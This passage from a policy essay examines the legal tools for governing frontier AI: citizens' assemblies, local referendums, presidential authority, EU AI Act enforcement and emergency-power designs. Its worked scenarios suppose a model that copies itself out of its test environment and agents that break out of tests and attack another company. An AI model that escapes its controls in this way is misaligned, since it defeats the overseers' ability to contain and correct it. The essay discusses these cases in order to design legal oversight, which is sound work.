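| A federal agency convenes an assembly that writes joint recommendations | Yes | The agency receives collective advice |
| A federal agency commissions a deliberative poll | Probably not | Members answer as individuals, though the survey normally needs approval from the White House budget office |
| Congress convenes an assembly to advise Congress | No | The Act concerns advice to the executive branch |
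| A university runs an assembly and sends an agency the report | Probably not | The agency neither created nor controls the group |
| A state or city convenes an assembly | No | State open-meeting laws may apply instead |

In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the Act didn't cover a committee of the American Bar Association that advised presidents on judicial nominees, even though the government regularly used its advice. The president's AI task force also appears to fall outside the Act, because all the members named so far are federal officials.

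Most of the Act's requirements would improve an assembly on frontier AI. The duty to balance viewpoints supports using quotas for attitudes to AI. The official's power to adjourn the assembly is a problem, especially if members are reviewing how that official's agency behaved in an emergency. Congress could avoid this by convening the assembly itself.

### Local votes, vested rights and pre-emption

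The Congress of Local and Regional Authorities' *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums* (2022) sets out the Venice Commission's guidance on popular votes. Under the code, a government may hold a referendum only if the constitution or a statute provides for one, and the text must comply with all higher law. An independent body should be able to review the text before the vote. Each question should contain only provisions that belong together, and a government must not use a referendum to bypass parliament. After an advisory vote, the executive or legislature should at least recommend a course of action, whereas residents of Monroeville, Ohio, received only a published total.

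The code isn't binding on American towns, and they can't follow all of its guidance on campaign money. It allows spending limits to keep the two sides reasonably equal. But the US Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that a state couldn't ban companies from spending on ballot campaigns, and the Court has been hostile to such limits since. Even if technology companies did outspend local campaigners by 100 to 1, an Ohio town couldn't simply cap their budgets.

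A town has only the powers that its state gives it. In Ohio, voters can overturn a council's legislative decisions, such as a rezoning, but not administrative ones, such as applying existing rules to a permit. Within those limits, voters can have a lot of control. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld a rule in Eastlake, Ohio, that required 55% of voters to approve land-use changes. That precedent helps the Ohio town that now requires a citywide vote on each large data centre.

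Even a valid vote may come too late to stop a particular project. A developer has a vested right when the law lets it finish under the old rules, usually because it already has approval or has spent money relying on one. The National Law Review notes that state law in many cases protects existing approvals from the November measures. Ohio's supreme court went further in 1960, holding that a city couldn't use a pending zoning change to deny a permit to an owner who had applied under the earlier rules. Campaigners who wait for a developer to apply before collecting signatures may therefore win the vote but fail to stop the project.

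Vested rights follow from the wider principle that people who rely on the law in good faith shouldn't suddenly lose by doing so. The Venice Commission accepts exceptions for unforeseen circumstances and vital public interests. An AI company halfway through a training run would have a weaker claim than a property developer with a building permit, since normally no authority has approved the run. A legislature should still give notice of new training rules where it safely can.

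A higher level of government can also override a lower one's rules, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2015 Ohio's supreme court held that Munroe Falls couldn't use its own permits to block an oil and gas well that the state had licensed. If Ohio's legislature gave the state sole control over data centres, that law could override many of the town votes in the same way. A state constitution outranks a state statute, which is a good legal argument for the statewide amendment that Conserve Ohio wants. Congress could override state rules on frontier AI. A president generally couldn't do so by order unless Congress or the Constitution had already granted that power.

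### What a leader may order, and whom

Donald Trump's order on the term "Super Intelligence" illustrates the limits of a leader's authority. Trump could require federal agencies to use the term because a government can choose its own vocabulary. He later wrote that Paul Atkins, chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, "will soon be making that term mandatory", but did not say for whom.

FIRE, an American free-speech group, distinguishes two readings. If the commission only requires its staff to use the term in official documents, there is generally no constitutional problem, and staff can still say "AI" in private life. If it requires listed companies to use the term in their reports to investors, that would be compelled speech, meaning the government forces people to express its message. American courts let agencies require companies to disclose plain facts, such as a product's ingredients,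 but "Super Intelligence" expresses an opinion about how impressive the technology is, so FIRE's objection is strong. The same distinction would apply to a federal assembly. The agency's briefing paper would probably have to use the new term, but the government couldn't make witnesses or private citizens use it.

Orders with economic effects need a firmer legal basis. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets a president regulate certain transactions to deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. Trump relied on it for the worldwide tariffs he announced on 2 April 2025, a use that The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) calls "novel". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* on 20 February 2026. As Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* explains, the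 Act allows a president to "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and a power to regulate doesn't necessarily include a power to tax.

The ruling shows that judges will read the words of a statute closely even after a president has declared an emergency, though the case didn't concern AI. The 1977 Act might support an order that stops a foreign company from renting American chips, but it is a poor basis for stopping an American company from training its own model on its own computers.

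Company heads can stop their own training without a new law, but they can't freely agree with rivals to slow down, because competition law restricts agreements to limit output. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's public-safety defense of its ban on competitive bidding. Congress can exempt companies from these rules, but encouragement from the president doesn't. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic on common audit standards would therefore carry much less legal risk than one on when each may train its next model.

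### A government tries to halt a training run

Suppose testers find on a Monday that a model has copied itself out of its test environment during training. The company wants to continue with extra safeguards, and the government wants a 14-day halt.

The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion.

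These powers mainly concern models on the EU market. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission probably couldn't halt the run in this example if the model was new and unreleased. It would have a better argument if the company was further training a model that Europeans already used. A member state might try to act on national security grounds, which the Act leaves to national governments, but it would need a basis in its own law.

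No US federal statute clearly lets the president or an agency halt a training run because the model is dangerous. The closest precedent for a president acting without one is from April 1952, when Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled that he could not do this without authorization from Congress. The bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, or a narrower one, would provide the authority to halt a training run.

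The rest of the process depends on that legal basis. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the EU's procedural rules of August 2026, which cover access to the model, independent experts, and the company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings before any fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reprints a passage that also gives providers the procedural rights in an older EU regulation on product checks. The table compares the two systems.

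| Step | EU, for a model on the market | US, if Congress had created a power to halt training |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Normally at least ten working days to respond; in an urgent case, the Commission can act first | A hearing before the halt, or promptly afterwards if the danger is imminent |
| Evidence | For risk-reduction measures, an evaluation that raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk | A record that gives a court good reasons for the decision |
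| Compensation | Only if the Commission committed a serious breach of the law | Unlikely for a short halt |
| Appeal | The EU's General Court, which can suspend a measure while it hears the case | A federal court, which can suspend an order within days |

The US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. An AI company would struggle to show that a two-week halt was worse. Even so, a legislature could compensate a company if the alarm turned out to be false, which would make companies less reluctant to report incidents.

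The halt is proportionate if it would work, no milder measure would work as well, and the harm isn't excessive for the benefit. EU courts apply this test directly. American courts apply narrower ones, but a legislature can write this test into the statute. If disconnecting the computers from the internet would contain the model, the government should order that instead. If it wouldn't, a halt is easier to justify than it may sound, because companies save copies of a model during training and can resume from one. If the run used 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, 14 days of idle chips would cost $67.2 million. A year would cost about $1.75 billion, so the government should have to show new evidence for each extension. An order to delete the model would need even stronger evidence, because nobody could reverse the deletion.

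If 70 of 100 assembly members say they would never accept a system that copies itself, their view is a good reason for the legislature to write a rule against self-copying. But their vote isn't evidence that a particular model has copied itself, which investigators still have to prove.

### Emergencies and the limits of law

The hardest case is a danger that existing statutes don't cover. Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) by claiming that the sovereign is whoever decides on the exception. He argued that no rule can describe every emergency in advance or list everything officials may need to do. Somebody must therefore decide when normal law no longer works and what to do instead, and he thought that person held the real power in the state, whatever the constitution provided.

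Law can limit the response to an emergency, even though he was right that legislators can't foresee every one. A statute written in 2020 probably wouldn't have mentioned agents that break out of a test and attack another company. But a statute can leave the kind of danger fairly open and still fix how long an order lasts, who must approve it and which rights it can't restrict.

Germany's constitution in Schmitt's time shows how the details of such limits can fail. Article 48 let the president take emergency measures, which stayed in force unless parliament demanded their repeal. But the president could also dissolve parliament. When it demanded repeal in July 1930, President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved it and issued new decrees.

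Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, update Schmitt's argument in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). In their view, a legislature in a crisis lacks the information and speed to direct the executive, so it hands over broad powers. Courts hesitate to contradict officials who claim that lives are at risk, and often rule only after the crisis has passed. Posner and Vermeule think that elections, public opinion and the need to be trusted still restrain a president, and do so better than law does.

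The tariff case supports part of this view. The Supreme Court ruled 324 days after Trump announced the tariffs, when businesses had already paid them for months. But the ruling removed the legal basis for many of the tariffs, which a purely political check had not done. Judges can assess tariffs more easily than secret evidence about a dangerous model, so the case doesn't show how a court would behave in an AI emergency. The steel case is a better test because it came during a war, and the Court decided it in 55 days.

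Posner and Vermeule's political check looks weak for frontier AI, because it works only if voters follow the subject and can judge whether an emergency is real. American voters have ranked AI below other issues, and much of the evidence would be secret. A president could therefore exaggerate a danger from AI, or ignore a real one, with little risk of losing votes.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Yale constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed laws that would let the executive act alone for a week or two, until the legislature could meet. After that, the state of emergency would end unless legislators renewed it, and each renewal would need a larger majority. The table shows his thresholds for a legislature in which all 100 members vote.

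| Period | Votes needed to continue | Opponents who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| First two months | 51 | 50 |
| Next two months | 60 | 41 |
| Next two months | 70 | 31 |
| Each two months after that | 80 | 21 |

Current American law does almost the reverse. A president can renew a declared emergency every year, and Congress can end it against the president's wishes only by a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. As few as 34 of 100 senators can therefore keep an emergency going, whereas under Ackerman's plan 21 opponents could end one after six months.

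Laurence Tribe and Patrick Gudridge, two other constitutional lawyers, objected in 2004 that such a scheme makes it too easy to treat rights as a matter of counting votes. An 80% majority can still do something terrible to the other 20%. Ackerman's scheme therefore needs courts and a list of rights that no majority can suspend. The Venice Commission's list includes the bans on torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment.

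Another objection, more specific to AI, is that the danger from frontier models could last for years, and 21 legislators could end a halt that was still needed. Ackerman was thinking of terrorist attacks, after which the danger of a second strike may fade. He would answer that a lasting danger needs an ordinary law, which a legislature can pass by its usual majority after a proper debate. That is hard in the United States, where a bill generally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome obstruction, and the president's signature. A halt could expire before its replacement passed. Still, expiry is the better default for wide powers over people, such as searches of private computers. For a narrow order to a few companies, a legislature could reasonably allow longer renewals by simple majority.

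Many responses to an AI incident don't require suspending rights. Companies in other dangerous industries accept inspections and closures under ordinary law. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld a statute that let inspectors immediately close a surface mine that posed an imminent danger, with a prompt hearing afterwards. A similar power over training runs would deal with most of the emergencies people worry about without anyone declaring a state of emergency.

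### Limits that an assembly agrees in advance

If an assembly sets limits on emergency powers in advance, its members don't know who will be in office when the powers are needed, so they have reason to imagine a leader they distrust as well as one they like. They could decide, for example, that a minister may halt a training run for 14 days but must tell a parliamentary committee within 24 hours and give a judge the evidence within three days.

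These limits would have no legal force until the legislature enacted them. Britain could adapt its general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which lets ministers make emergency regulations if ordinary law is too slow or inadequate. The regulations last at most 30 days, and lapse sooner unless both houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. They can't amend the Human Rights Act. An assembly could ask whether 30 days is right for a training run, or whether ministers should need outside technical advice before they act.

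Members can't authorise what the constitution forbids. Even if 90 of 100 agreed that ministers should read everyone's conversations with chatbots during an attack, a court could still find the measure unlawful. A future minister might also treat the assembly's limits as permission, and order the full 14 days because "the people" accepted it. The statute should state that the limits are maximums and that every order must be necessary on its own facts. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has asked governments to assess themselves against the Venice Commission's checklist before they adopt emergency measures. Members of the citizens' assembly could check their draft against the same list.

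### Whether law is too slow for frontier AI

People who want faster action can point to the AI Act as an example of slow legislation. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and could enforce its rules on general-purpose models only from August 2026. Companies released several generations of models in between. Anyone who believes the danger will arrive within a year would find a five-year process too slow.

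This objection is serious when applied to the speed of lawmaking, but much weaker when applied to legal limits on a halt. Once a power exists, an official can use it within hours and defend the decision in court later, as the mine inspectors could. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the EU's draft procedural rules also provided for interim measures in urgent cases. A leader without that legal power has to negotiate with the company while the run continues, or give an order that the company's lawyers will tell it to ignore.

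Legislatures can also write laws that go out of date more slowly. A statute could forbid companies to continue training a system that escapes its controls, and let a regulator update the tests for escape every few months. Companies would then know their duty in advance even if the tests changed. The Venice Commission accepts this kind of delegation as long as the legislature defines its limits. It regards stable law as useful but "not an end in itself".

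Court review could still delay a justified halt. A judge may suspend the order because the government's evidence is poor, allowing a dangerous run to resume for a few days. A legislature can reduce this risk by giving such cases to judges with technical advisers and by keeping an order in force until a first hearing within, say, 72 hours. Removing the judge would save those three days, but then no one could correct a government that halted the wrong company's run, or halted a run as a favour to a friend at a rival company.
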